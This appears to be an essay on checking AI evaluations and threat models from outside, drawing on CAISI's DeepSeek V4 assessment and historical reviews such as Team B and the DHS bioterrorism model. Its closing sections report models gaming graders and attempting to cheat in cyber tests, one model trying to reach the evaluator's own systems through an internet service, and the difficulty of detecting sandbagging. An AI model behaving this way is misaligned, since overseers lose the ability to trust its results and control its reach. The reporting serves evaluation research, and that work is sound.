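In May 2026, CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and put it about eight months behind the leading American models. The evaluation compares capabilities without describing an attacker or a route to harm, or estimating risk, so it can't show whether CAISI's threat models are any good. It is still a useful test of transparency, because if outsiders can't check this evaluation, they are unlikely to be able to check a classified one. Most of the reasons for secrecy hardly apply here, since anyone can download the model and the school mathematics problems used to test it wouldn't help anyone make a weapon.

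The answer also matters politically. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, about an earlier evaluation in 2025, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that "American AI dominates". Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's argument that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China. By that argument, an eight-month lead would allow a much longer slowdown than a three-month lead.

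CAISI arrived at its figure in five steps:

1. It collected results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, recording how each model did on each task.
2. It assumed that every model has a single level of ability, θ, and every task a single level of difficulty, δ. The chance of success is then 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), which is 50% when ability equals difficulty and rises as ability pulls ahead. Psychologists use the same idea, called item response theory, to score exams.
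3. It looked for the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results. It gave equal weight to each of five fields, and to each benchmark within a field.
4. It put the abilities on a scale where an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of tasks on which DeepSeek V4 had an even chance.
5. It plotted the scores against release dates. DeepSeek V4 came out roughly level with GPT-5, which was about eight months older.

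The table gives the scores on nine of the benchmarks for DeepSeek V4, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which came out about two months before DeepSeek V4.

| Benchmark | Field | DeepSeek V4 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 32% (estimate) | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (held out) | Software | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
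| ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |

The two held-out tests use private tasks, which should not be in models' training data. CAISI built one of them, PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. The ARC Prize Foundation runs the other, a reasoning test, and a few third parties may have seen its tasks.

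### What a reader can recompute

Outsiders can do a rough check from the table alone. A simple average over all nine tests gives DeepSeek V4 72% and Opus 4.6 77%. Without the cyber test, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, DeepSeek V4 averages 87.8% and Opus 4.6 87.2%. On this crude measure, those three tests account for all of DeepSeek V4's deficit. They also weigh heavily in CAISI's method. The cyber and reasoning fields have only one test each in the table, so the three tests would make up half the score if it depended on these nine alone.

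The three tests may still be the right ones. Both models score above 90% in mathematics, which leaves little room to tell them apart, and perhaps only the harder tests can still do so. But the choice of tests matters much more than CAISI's margin of error suggests. The margin on DeepSeek V4's score is 28 points either way, which is only about half a month of progress if the American frontier rose from about 800 to 1,260 in eight months.

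Readers can't recompute the eight-month figure because CAISI's table covers only nine of the 16 benchmarks and four of the 35 models, and has no task-by-task results. Anyone with enough computing power could repeat the public tests on DeepSeek V4, since CAISI describes its settings and budgets. But they would have to trust CAISI about PortBench and about the cyber score, which CAISI estimated from a subset of the tasks without saying how large it was. PortBench also awards partial marks, while the published formula assumes that a model either solves a task or doesn't, and CAISI doesn't explain how it reconciled the two.

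CAISI could fix much of this without revealing any questions. The Stanford AIMS Lab describes the results of any AI evaluation as a table with a row for each model and a column for each question. CAISI could publish that table with an ID number in place of each private question. Outsiders could then refit the scores, change the weights or drop a benchmark, and see whether the eight-month figure changed. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing such data and shows how researchers can use it to find questions that don't work as intended, or benchmarks that partly measure something irrelevant such as formatting.

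The cost comparison is also only partly open. CAISI looked for an American model to compare with DeepSeek V4 and excluded any that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token (a short chunk of text), which left only OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek V4 cost less on five of seven benchmarks. Across all seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini to 41% more expensive.

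A reader can check the prices. DeepSeek V4 costs $3.48 per million output tokens and $1.74 per million fresh input tokens, while GPT-5.4 mini costs $4.50 and $0.75. Which is cheaper therefore depends on how much each model reads and writes, but CAISI doesn't give the token counts or define "significantly". An American model with a higher price per token might have been cheaper overall because it used fewer tokens, and the filter would have removed it. Removing possible rivals could only make DeepSeek V4 look better on cost, so this choice at least doesn't look rigged against it.

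### The critics and CAISI's case

In the open-models newsletter *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) blame the same three tests for the size of the gap. They object that CAISI ran only part of the cyber test on DeepSeek V4, that PortBench is private, and that CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. An index from the research group Epoch AI applies a similar statistical method to other benchmarks and puts the gap at three to seven months.

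They also think CAISI's tests understated what the models can do. CAISI gave each model a simple set-up with a fixed budget, although programmers use purpose-built tools such as Claude Code, and models train in such tools. The complaint about elicitation is fair, but better tools might help the American models just as much. Of the two critics, Brand thinks open models are closer to closed ones than Lambert does. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, had already argued that a single number doesn't show which capabilities it covers. An official worried about hacking would learn more from the cyber row of the table than from the single figure of "eight months".

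CAISI has a decent case for its design. It says it committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. It gave every model the same kind of set-up to make the results comparable, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check it was running the model properly. The private tests guard against models that have already seen the answers. A developer can also choose which results to report, and DeepSeek V4 did look better on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose.

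CAISI overstates the disagreement, though. It says that DeepSeek's data put the model about level with American models only two months older. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, puts it roughly three to six months behind the frontier. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* considers that broadly consistent with estimates of a seven-month American lead. By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* was reporting estimates of three to nine months for newer models. Eight months is towards the high end but not unreasonable. Outsiders can't work out how much of that figure comes from a test they have never seen.

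CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 was more open. CAISI labelled each benchmark as public or private, gave standard errors, and disclosed that a prompt from the developer had raised GLM-5.2's mathematics scores by 5–10%. CAISI put GLM-5.2 level with an American model about six months older. But it had dropped ARC-AGI-2 and added ExploitBench, so readers can't tell how much of the change in the gap from eight months to six came from the new model rather than the new set of tests.

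### Between full secrecy and full publication

An evaluator could publish a register of its assumptions and the evidence for each, with the dangerous parts redacted. This would be the best way for outsiders to find assumptions that are false or out of date. If AISI's register in June 2026 had listed internet access as an acceptable risk that nobody had reviewed since an earlier generation of models, an outsider might well have objected before the July incident.

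Officials might redact whatever embarrasses them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' safety policies, recommends setting the criteria for redaction in advance to limit discretion. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), on outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, describes a rule that lets a developer remove commercial or security secrets but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The evaluators could also say whether a redaction affects their conclusions. AISI would make the redactions in its own register, so somebody else would have to say whether they affect the conclusions. The register should also give the number and general subject of the hidden entries, or readers won't know whether an assumption is secret or missing.

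An evaluator could also change the tests or the pass mark after seeing the results. Fixing the method before testing would catch this error, and the evaluator can do so without revealing the plan. It publishes a dated hash of the document, which is a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters a word. When the evaluator later releases the plan, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the plan is the original. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, includes hashes of this kind. If CAISI published one, readers could later check that it chose its benchmarks in advance.

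An evaluator could cheat by hashing ten different plans and later revealing the convenient one, so it should enter every plan in a numbered public log. If the secret is short, such as a 70% threshold, an outsider could guess it by hashing every percentage and comparing the results with the published hash. Adding a long random string to the document before hashing it prevents this. But hashing can't reveal that an assumption in the plan was wrong. AISI could have hashed its July test plan, followed it exactly and still let its agents onto the internet.

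Delayed release is most useful for finding mistakes in the tests themselves. Once an evaluator has retired a test, it can publish the questions and marking schemes so that outside experts can look for wrong answers, ambiguous wording and tasks that no real attacker would need to do. They can also compare the evaluator's old assumptions with what happened later. The delay addresses most concerns about manipulation, since a developer gains little by training on a retired test. But it doesn't make it safe to publish a question that would still help someone grow a virus, and any errors it reveals come too late for the models that took the test.

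Reviewers with security clearance could read the assumptions that can never be made public, compare the attackers in AISI's tests with those in the intelligence, and check whether any evidence supports a classified threshold. They could also find out whether officials had used secrecy to cover an ordinary mistake. The public would have to trust the reviewers, so their terms of work and what they may publish matter a great deal. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* sets out several levels of disclosure for reviews of developers. At one level, the public learns only that a review took place, who it covered and when. A fuller summary would give the main findings, the access the reviewers had and what they remained unsure about. MPs could then ask AISI what it had done about a bad assumption without learning the secret behind it.

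## What happened when other official threat models were reviewed from outside?

Between 1976 and 2023, American and British officials let outsiders review four secret threat models, which covered Soviet forces, bioterrorism, attacks on nuclear plants and national emergencies. All four reviews raised useful criticisms, but two also led to disputes that anyone planning a review of AISI or CAISI would want to avoid.

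### The bioterrorism assessment

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a computer model that ranked 28 biological agents by the risk that terrorists would use them. The ranking was supposed to guide spending on biodefence. DHS then paid for an outside review by the National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academies. The National Research Council (2008) gave the job to a committee of 13 specialists, mostly in statistics, risk analysis and public health.

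The model was an event tree, a method that engineers developed to study accidents in nuclear reactors. An event tree breaks an attack into stages. Each stage branches into possible outcomes, each outcome has a probability, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that sequence. DHS used probabilities supplied by experts for both chance events and terrorists' decisions, such as which agent to use.

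The committee's main objection was that a terrorist, unlike a faulty valve, can study the defences and look for the weakest point. The National Research Council therefore argued that the analysis should calculate the probability of a terrorist's choice rather than take it as a fixed input.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that terrorists can attack by route A, which would kill 1,000 people, or route B, which would kill 600. Experts think there is an 80% chance they will choose A. The government can afford one of two defences. A concentrated defence would cut the deaths from A to 100 but leave those from B at 600, while a broad defence would cut the deaths from either route to 400.

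| Defence | Expected deaths if 80% still choose A | Deaths if attackers always choose the deadlier route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 920 | 1,000 |
| Concentrated | 200 | 600 |
| Broad | 400 | 400 |

If the probabilities of attack are fixed, the concentrated defence looks twice as good as the broad one. But if attackers notice that A is now well defended and switch to B, the concentrated defence is the worse choice. A government that relied on the model would then have bought the wrong defence, even if the experts were right about what terrorists preferred before it acted.

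Attackers switch methods when the one they prefer gets harder. The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the review, gives the example of terrorists who turn from hijacking planes to bombing them. A novice who downloads an open AI model because a closed one refused to help makes much the same switch.

Adaptation also affects what a government should keep secret. In the example, the fixed probabilities would give the right answer if attackers never found out about the concentrated defence, because they would have no reason to switch. Secrecy would then save many lives. But if a defence only cut the deaths from A to 700, A would still be the deadlier route, and attackers who wanted to kill as many people as possible would choose it whether or not they knew about the defence. The committee likewise argued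 that there is little sense in going to great lengths to hide a defence that would not change how attackers rank their options.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) did not accept the criticism. Its *DHS S&T Technical Review of NRC Draft Report* (2008) replied that intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims and decisions when they estimated the probabilities. It also objected that the committee's alternatives assumed that terrorists always know which choice will kill the most people. DHS argued that this was unlikely, since the US government could not always predict that itself, even after years of building models. A realistic model would need data on what terrorists believe would happen, and DHS had none.

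DHS had a good point about the alternatives, but it doesn't justify using fixed probabilities. Even if analysts thought hard about what terrorists want, a single probability stays the same whichever defence the government buys. In the example, the concentrated defence is better as long as fewer than 60% of attackers choose B after the government builds it. The fixed model puts that share at 20%, and the worst case puts it at 100%. Officials don't need the exact figure, but they do need to ask whether it is likely to be above or below 60%, and fixed probabilities don't prompt them to.

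The dispute continued in the academic literature. In *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (2009), Gregory Parnell, who had chaired the committee, worked with Smith and Moxley to model attackers who can observe weaknesses. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues disagreed with the committee in *Improving Homeland Security Decisions*. Steve Bennett had managed the DHS assessment. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011) supported the committee's position on the grounds that attackers can research their options before they choose.

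### What the committee found inside the model

Some of the committee's other findings required access to the details. DHS reported each agent's risk as a share of the total, but not the total itself. If two agents had 60% and 40% of the risk, and a new alarm system cut the deaths from both by two-thirds, their shares would still be 60% and 40%. The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* uses a similar example to show that a threefold improvement in the country's defences would not change any published result. Without the total, nobody could independently reproduce the results either.

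DHS replied that it had explained the calculation and that the White House had asked for relative risks. That was a fair defence of the ranking, but it didn't address the complaint, because readers who knew that DHS had divided by the total still couldn't tell what the total was.

The committee also found a mistake in a formula for the average number of attacks that terrorists would complete before someone stopped them. If each further attack has a 90% chance of success, the average should be 10. The original formula gave 1.25, and the corrected version the committee later received gave 91. DHS said that this was the only real error among those the committee alleged, that the error did not affect the results, and that DHS had since corrected it.

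The committee called the method "adequate but incomplete" in its interim report, but said in its final report that nobody should base decisions on the assessment until DHS had fixed the problems. It attributed the change mainly to receiving the full DHS report only after it had written the interim one. DHS disputed this. Its records showed that it had sent copies to the chair, one other member and the Academies' headquarters on 16 October 2006, which it said was at least three months before the interim report came out. But the Council says it issued the interim report electronically in November 2006, so at best two of the 13 members had a few weeks to read a long technical document.

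The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published the review and its rebuttal together. In its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* (2008), DHS promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations". It said it had already adopted several for its 2008 assessment and planned to explore other kinds of model from 2009. But it kept the programme. GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012) found that DHS had spent at least $70 million on more than 20 such assessments since 2004, and asked for more specific guidance on how to use them. Years later, GAO found that the bioterrorism assessment was still the main basis for the research agenda at DHS's biodefence laboratory. DHS may have repaired the model, or it may have carried on much as before.

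### The attack a nuclear plant must repel

American nuclear plants must be able to defend themselves against an imagined attack called the design basis threat, which includes details such as the number of attackers and their weapons. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an independent federal agency, made the threat more demanding in April 2003 in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. A House of Representatives subcommittee then asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to review how the commission had revised it.

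GAO's investigators could compare what the commission's threat analysts had recommended with what the commission adopted. GAO put some of the details in a classified version of its report and published the rest. *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) found the process generally logical, and the number of attackers was broadly in line with what the analysts had first proposed. But the analysts had changed some of their other recommendations after hearing from the nuclear industry, which objected to certain weapons. The commission's officials attributed the changes to further study of the intelligence. GAO did not say this was false, but it was concerned that the process made it look as if the industry's view of what it could reasonably defend against had shaped the description of the threat.

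Plant owners have legitimate concerns about cost, and private guards can't be expected to fight off an army. But what attackers could bring is a separate question from what guards should have to stop. If officials remove a weapon from the threat model because guards can't stop it, every plant can pass its security tests while remaining open to an attack with that weapon. Keeping the weapon in the threat model but excusing plants from defending against it lets everyone see the gap, and the government can then decide whether to fill it.

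GAO also criticised the five commissioners, who had made their own changes based on what they thought a private guard force could reasonably handle. They had no explicit criteria for deciding this, so GAO recommended that they write some. Danielle Brian of the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight went further than GAO. In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, she called the report "shocking" and said it showed inappropriate influence by the industry.

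According to GAO, the commission changed its procedure so that its threat analysts now give senior managers an initial assessment before anyone asks the industry for its views, and a different branch does the first evaluation of the replies. The industry can still object, but the analysts' initial view is now recorded first.

Congress had already required the commission in 2005 to consider 12 factors when revising the design basis threat, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008). These included attacks on shipments of spent fuel and attackers with sophisticated knowledge of how a plant works. The commission proposed new rules based on the assumption that attackers might, for example, work in several teams and be willing to die (Congressional Research Service, 2006). A legislature can influence a secret threat model in this way by publishing the questions that officials have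 to answer, without seeing or publishing the answers.

### Britain's national risk assessment

The UK government keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment of dangers that could cause a national emergency, and publishes a shorter National Risk Register. In 2021, the Cabinet Office asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the method behind the 2019 assessment. The Academy's *National Security Risk Assessment Methodology Review*, led by Joan Cordiner, an engineer at the University of Sheffield, examined how officials built and compared their scenarios. Reviewers can criticise that method without deciding whether each secret entry is right.

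For each risk, officials had typically planned around a reasonable worst case, the most severe version they considered plausible. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* recommended exploring a range of scenarios instead. A single scenario gives departments something definite to prepare for, but it can leave them unprepared for an emergency that works differently, even if it is no worse.

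Two epidemics that would each kill 100,000 people would look the same in a risk register that records only the worst plausible death toll, even if they required different preparations. Isolating the sick works well if people become infectious only after they feel ill, but the government needs mass testing if people spread the disease for days before they have symptoms. A country that had prepared for the first kind of epidemic would be poorly prepared for the second. Britain had planned mainly for pandemic influenza before COVID-19 arrived, and the Academy later noted that the public inquiry had found strategic flaws in how the country assessed its risks.

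AI threat models can go wrong in the same way if an evaluator treats a lone novice as the worst case and assumes that this also covers a trained team with agents.

The Academy made 13 recommendations. The University of Sheffield (2023) reports that the findings contributed to the government's resilience framework at the end of 2022, and its *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review* (2023) adds that they also led to changes in the 2023 risk assessment and the public register. In *Academy comments on government response to COVID Inquiry*, the Royal Academy of Engineering later welcomed the government's progress. This review probably caused the least conflict of the four, because it dealt with the method and the office that owned the method had asked for help. The review was commissioned in 2021, but the public could not read the Academy's lessons from it until April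 2023.

### Team B

In the 1970s, American intelligence agencies produced regular joint estimates of Soviet nuclear forces. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, thought the estimates understated the Soviet threat. In 1976, it persuaded the director of central intelligence, George H. W. Bush, to let outsiders compete with the agencies' analysts. Of the three outside panels, one studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles, another studied Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft, and the third, which people usually mean by "Team B", studied what Soviet leaders wanted.

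The outsiders worked from the same highly classified data as the government's analysts, according to *Team B*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the panel on Soviet aims. The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) records that those present included two generals and Paul Wolfowitz, who later became a prominent advocate of the Iraq war. The panel's main criticism was that the analysts had assumed Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war much as Americans did. Pipes and his colleagues thought the Soviet Union was seeking superiority and might believe it could fight and win a nuclear war.

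It was reasonable to question that assumption, because an analyst who counts missiles accurately can still misjudge the danger by assuming that their owners share the analyst's aims. But Pipes's panel replaced one strong assumption with another and had no one to challenge the new one.

The Senate Intelligence Committee investigated the exercise and published its findings in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability*. It accepted that outside review was legitimate and found that the outsiders had made some valid criticisms, especially about technical intelligence. But it concluded that the exercise was less useful than it could have been, partly because the panel on Soviet aims represented only one segment of opinion. The committee deliberately did not say whose estimates were correct.

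Critics have been much harsher. Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel* quotes the charge that the panel members "were all hard-liners" and that someone leaked the exercise to the press to influence the 1976 presidential election. Paul Warnke, an arms control official quoted in Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B*, did not address whether outsiders could usefully assess Soviet capabilities, but thought it should have been obvious that they could not produce a useful independent analysis of Soviet objectives. The distinction between capabilities and objectives also applies to AI. Whether a model can help someone assemble a plasmid is easier to settle than how many people want to start an epidemic, so reviewers' politics will probably affect answers to the second question more.

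Team B's defenders think it was right about how analysts go wrong. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) points to rivalry between agencies and a habit of looking at each Soviet weapons programme in isolation, and argues that some of these faults still weaken American assessments. The panel's one-sided membership also has a reasonable defence. The panel's job was to produce an alternative view, and people who mostly agreed with the agencies were unlikely to produce one. That justifies using a one-sided panel to argue for a view, but not to decide which view is right.

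CIA staff were unsure what to make of the exercise. The CIA's draft memo *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977) considered whether it was "a useful but unsteady step in the right direction". Another internal memo proposed more work on Soviet aims, probably with outside scholars, and asked for any differences in interpretation to be stated clearly. So one lasting effect may have been that the agencies took a neglected question seriously.

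### What made a review useful

The bioterrorism committee gave DHS a mild verdict when it knew the model mostly from briefings, and a severe one after reading the full report. Slides seldom show a wrong formula or a missing total. Reviewers can also be misled by seeing the wrong material. DHS complained that the chapter on the effects of an attack criticised a disease model DHS was considering for 2008, not the one it had mainly used in 2006. DHS traced the mistake to an outside epidemiologist who had heard most of one briefing and emailed his impressions. Anyone reviewing AISI's threat model for novices would need the tests, the scores and the reasoning that connects them, all from the same version.

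A public version of a review lets outsiders judge the reviewers as well as the officials. DHS posted the review and its own 23-page reply on the same web page, so readers can see that DHS was persuasive about the disease model but not about the missing total. Team B's report was Top Secret, so the public argument began with leaks, and people outside government could not check either side.

DHS's reply also shows the limits of a duty to respond. Officials had to read the criticism closely, and their reply exposed weak points in the criticism, but DHS decided for itself which recommendations were credible. GAO follows up better by listing what the agency has done about each recommendation, which is how outsiders know that the nuclear commission moved industry feedback to a later stage.

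Officials can reply too early as well as too late. DHS received the draft in January 2008 for a security review, meant to catch secrets before publication, and used it to dispute the science. The committee then made only a few changes, and the report came out that September. Letting an agency correct factual errors is sensible, but it is better to do this openly than during a security review.

Reviewers with different views are valuable only if readers can see where they differ. The bioterrorism committee had a wider range of views than Team B. According to DHS, one member, Stephen Pollock, defended the department in a meeting by saying that intelligence analysts could have taken terrorists' reasoning into account in their probabilities. DHS complained that the final report left out his defense. The committee's chair had written the appendix on one of the alternative models that the report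 recommended, which is a reason to get another expert's opinion of that model.

Finding that other expert can be difficult. The Department of Homeland Security asked leading risk analysts for their views on the dispute, and its supporting papers list Vicki Bier and John Garrick among them. Bier had reviewed the Council's draft, and Garrick had overseen the Council's review process. If the United States had so few recognised experts on terrorism risk in 2008, a government looking for people who understand both virology and AI agents today will probably keep finding the same candidates.

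### Where the comparison with AI fails

The bioterrorism review took 25 months from the committee's first meeting to publication. DHS updated its assessment every two years, so the next edition was already due. A review that slow would have fallen much further behind in AI. GPT-5.5, which CAISI was treating as a leading model in May 2026, never tried to deliver malicious code in AISI's simulations. By September, AISI was testing GPT-6 Astra, which tried to do so in about a third of runs. A two-year review of the first result would have described a danger that had since changed.

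Criticism of method stays valid for longer. The objection to fixed probabilities and the advice to consider more than one scenario are as sound now as they were in 2008. But a review of whether a particular barrier still holds, such as novices' lack of laboratory skill, would need to be much faster than any of these four.

The reviewers of the older threat models also had more evidence to work with, although it had gaps. There had been no run of successful attacks on American nuclear plants to learn from, and the bioterrorism committee complained that good data on many pathogens did not exist. But intelligence agencies had followed terrorist groups for decades, and DHS drew on more than 2,800 scientific articles for its figures on infectious diseases. For AI, the closest equivalents are a few trials with volunteers, some using models that companies have since replaced, and a handful of incidents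 from 2026. A reviewer of AISI's threat model may often have to conclude that there is no good evidence for or against an assumption, which would still be useful for a minister to know.

The biggest difference is that AISI and CAISI need the cooperation of the companies whose models they test. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could order a plant to hire more guards, and GAO still worried that the industry had influenced the commission's threat model. AISI can't order developers to do anything, and a company that dislikes AISI's assumptions could delay access to its next model. AISI's staff would know this without being told.

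AISI could copy part of the nuclear commission's remedy by recording its view of the attackers before it asks developers to comment. It couldn't copy all of it, because only the developer can explain some of what a model does and which safeguards will be running when it goes on sale. Companies may also not always benefit from a weaker imagined attacker. Nuclear plant owners did because guards cost money, and an AI company usually would too, but a company that sells closed models might also benefit from exaggerated fear of open ones. A reviewer who looked only for assumptions that developers had softened would miss that exaggeration.

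## How can adversarial testing expose wrong assumptions?

The scientists who reviewed the American bioterrorism assessment could argue that terrorists adapt to defences, but they couldn't observe it happening. AI evaluators have the model, so they can run experiments designed to prove their own assumptions wrong. AISI and CAISI have done this for four assumptions behind their tests and threat models, and all four proved unreliable, though to very different degrees.

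### "We measured the model's full ability"

The evaluator decides how many tokens an AI agent may read and write before the test ends. If the limit is too low, a model that ran out of tokens gets the same score as one that would never have found the answer.

AISI and Irregular, a company that also runs cyber evaluations, checked this by raising the token limit. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports that recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, while older models gained less. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average run at the higher limit cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60, so even a lone attacker could afford the extra attempts that evaluators had left out.

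A few months later, AISI worked out how much this changed the best models' 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes four times out of five. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the leading models' horizon on cyber tasks was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. If a government had decided to act once models could do a full working day of hacking, it would have concluded from the first test that it could wait, even though the models had already passed that threshold with the larger token budget.

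The budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. If horizons doubled every four months at the smaller budget, they would double every two and a half months at the larger one. Over a year, they would grow 28-fold rather than eightfold, a difference that matters when deciding how often to review a threat model.

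Low token limits distort test results most on long tasks, because agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. No model that AISI tested could finish The Last Ones, the simulated network that takes an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. Long, multi-stage attacks are also the ones a government would most want to know about.

Cyber tasks may be a special case, though. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) also raised the budget on tests in other fields. The table gives the average gain for six models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

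| Benchmark | Subject | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
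| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 (on the test's own scale) |

The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems, and results varied widely between models. Where the usual limit is a range, the gain is measured from the top of that range, and this choice makes a big difference. AISI says that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Both figures can be right, because most of the improvement came at token limits that some evaluators already use. Readers who saw only one figure would get a very different idea of how much ordinary tests miss, depending on which one they saw.

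Medical scores hardly changed. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program, and helps little when feedback is weak or missing. The experiment gives this some support. In half the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing the model to submit more answers raised its score by 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 points without it. Even the 9.3-point gain is generous, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of the model's answers was right, including answers it later dropped.

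Testing a model with a huge budget and instant feedback seems realistic for hacking, because a hacker finds out within seconds whether an attack worked. The same approach could easily exaggerate the help a model gives at the laboratory bench, though none of these experiments measured that. A novice trying to grow cells has to wait days for a result and may not know what went wrong. If a model gives that novice six protocols and only one is good, the novice still has to pick the right one.

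McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting how a score changes with the budget instead of a single number. A government can then learn about well-funded attackers from the top of the curve and poor ones from the bottom. This seems right to me for threat models too, because it makes the budget a stated part of the attacker's description, which others can dispute.

AISI now tests models at several budgets and is trying to work out the smallest one that gives an informative result.

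### "The score means what we think"

Cheating can make a model look stronger than it is, just as a tight budget makes it look weaker. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe how CAISI searched its old test records for cases where a model had exploited a gap between what a task was supposed to measure and how it worked in practice. In some cases the model had found the answer somewhere it shouldn't have looked, and in others it had satisfied the automatic grader without doing the task.

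Models cheated successfully in 0.3% of runs on each of two public benchmarks, and in 4.8% of runs on CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, where a model has to attack a server through a known software flaw. These are minimum figures because the search may have missed cases.

Averages can also hide which model is responsible. On SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark, CAISI checked five models on 498 tasks each and found five solutions that passed the automatic tests without properly fixing the software. That is 0.2% of all runs, but OpenAI's o4-mini produced all five, a rate of 1% for that model. On CVE-Bench, several models found unintended solutions to the same few tasks, which points to faults in the tasks that CAISI could repair. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones.

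AISI counted attempts to cheat, whether or not they worked. An AI monitor read the records of its cyber tests and flagged any action that broke the rules or went outside the task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that every model it checked had tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) gives 475 runs per model, which would make about 67 attempts. Comparing the 14.1% with CAISI's 4.8% doesn't show whose tests are easier to cheat on, because CAISI counted only successes.

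More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less often than others, so AISI thinks how a developer trains a model matters more than the model's raw ability. Asking the models about their cheating didn't help much. They described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it.

AISI's staff read the records behind its published results by hand and, to the best of their knowledge, no model has raised a published score by cheating. This is somewhat reassuring, but they would report the same thing if a model had cheated well enough to fool them. Checking by hand also takes time that evaluators may not have before a release. AISI notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

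Whether cheating on a test makes a model look more dangerous than it is depends on the threat model. Suppose a model is asked to break into a server through a particular flaw, but knocks the server offline by cruder means. If the worry is data theft, the model hasn't shown that it can steal any, and counting the run as a success overstates the threat. But if the worry is someone shutting down a hospital's computers, the model has done what the attacker wanted, and discarding the run understates the threat. An evaluator should count such runs separately and say which threat each one is relevant to.

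AISI's July post describes a task that staff had set up wrongly, so that nobody could solve it. The model kept trying, and even tried to reach AISI's own evaluation systems through an outside service on the internet. This set off AISI's security alarm, and AISI tightened its systems. The attacks on outsiders began in another cyber test four days after the post appeared.

### "The model is not hiding ability"

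AISI has said that it hasn't caught a model sandbagging without instructions to do so. How reassuring this is depends on how well AISI can detect sandbagging, which it tested with a game in 2025.

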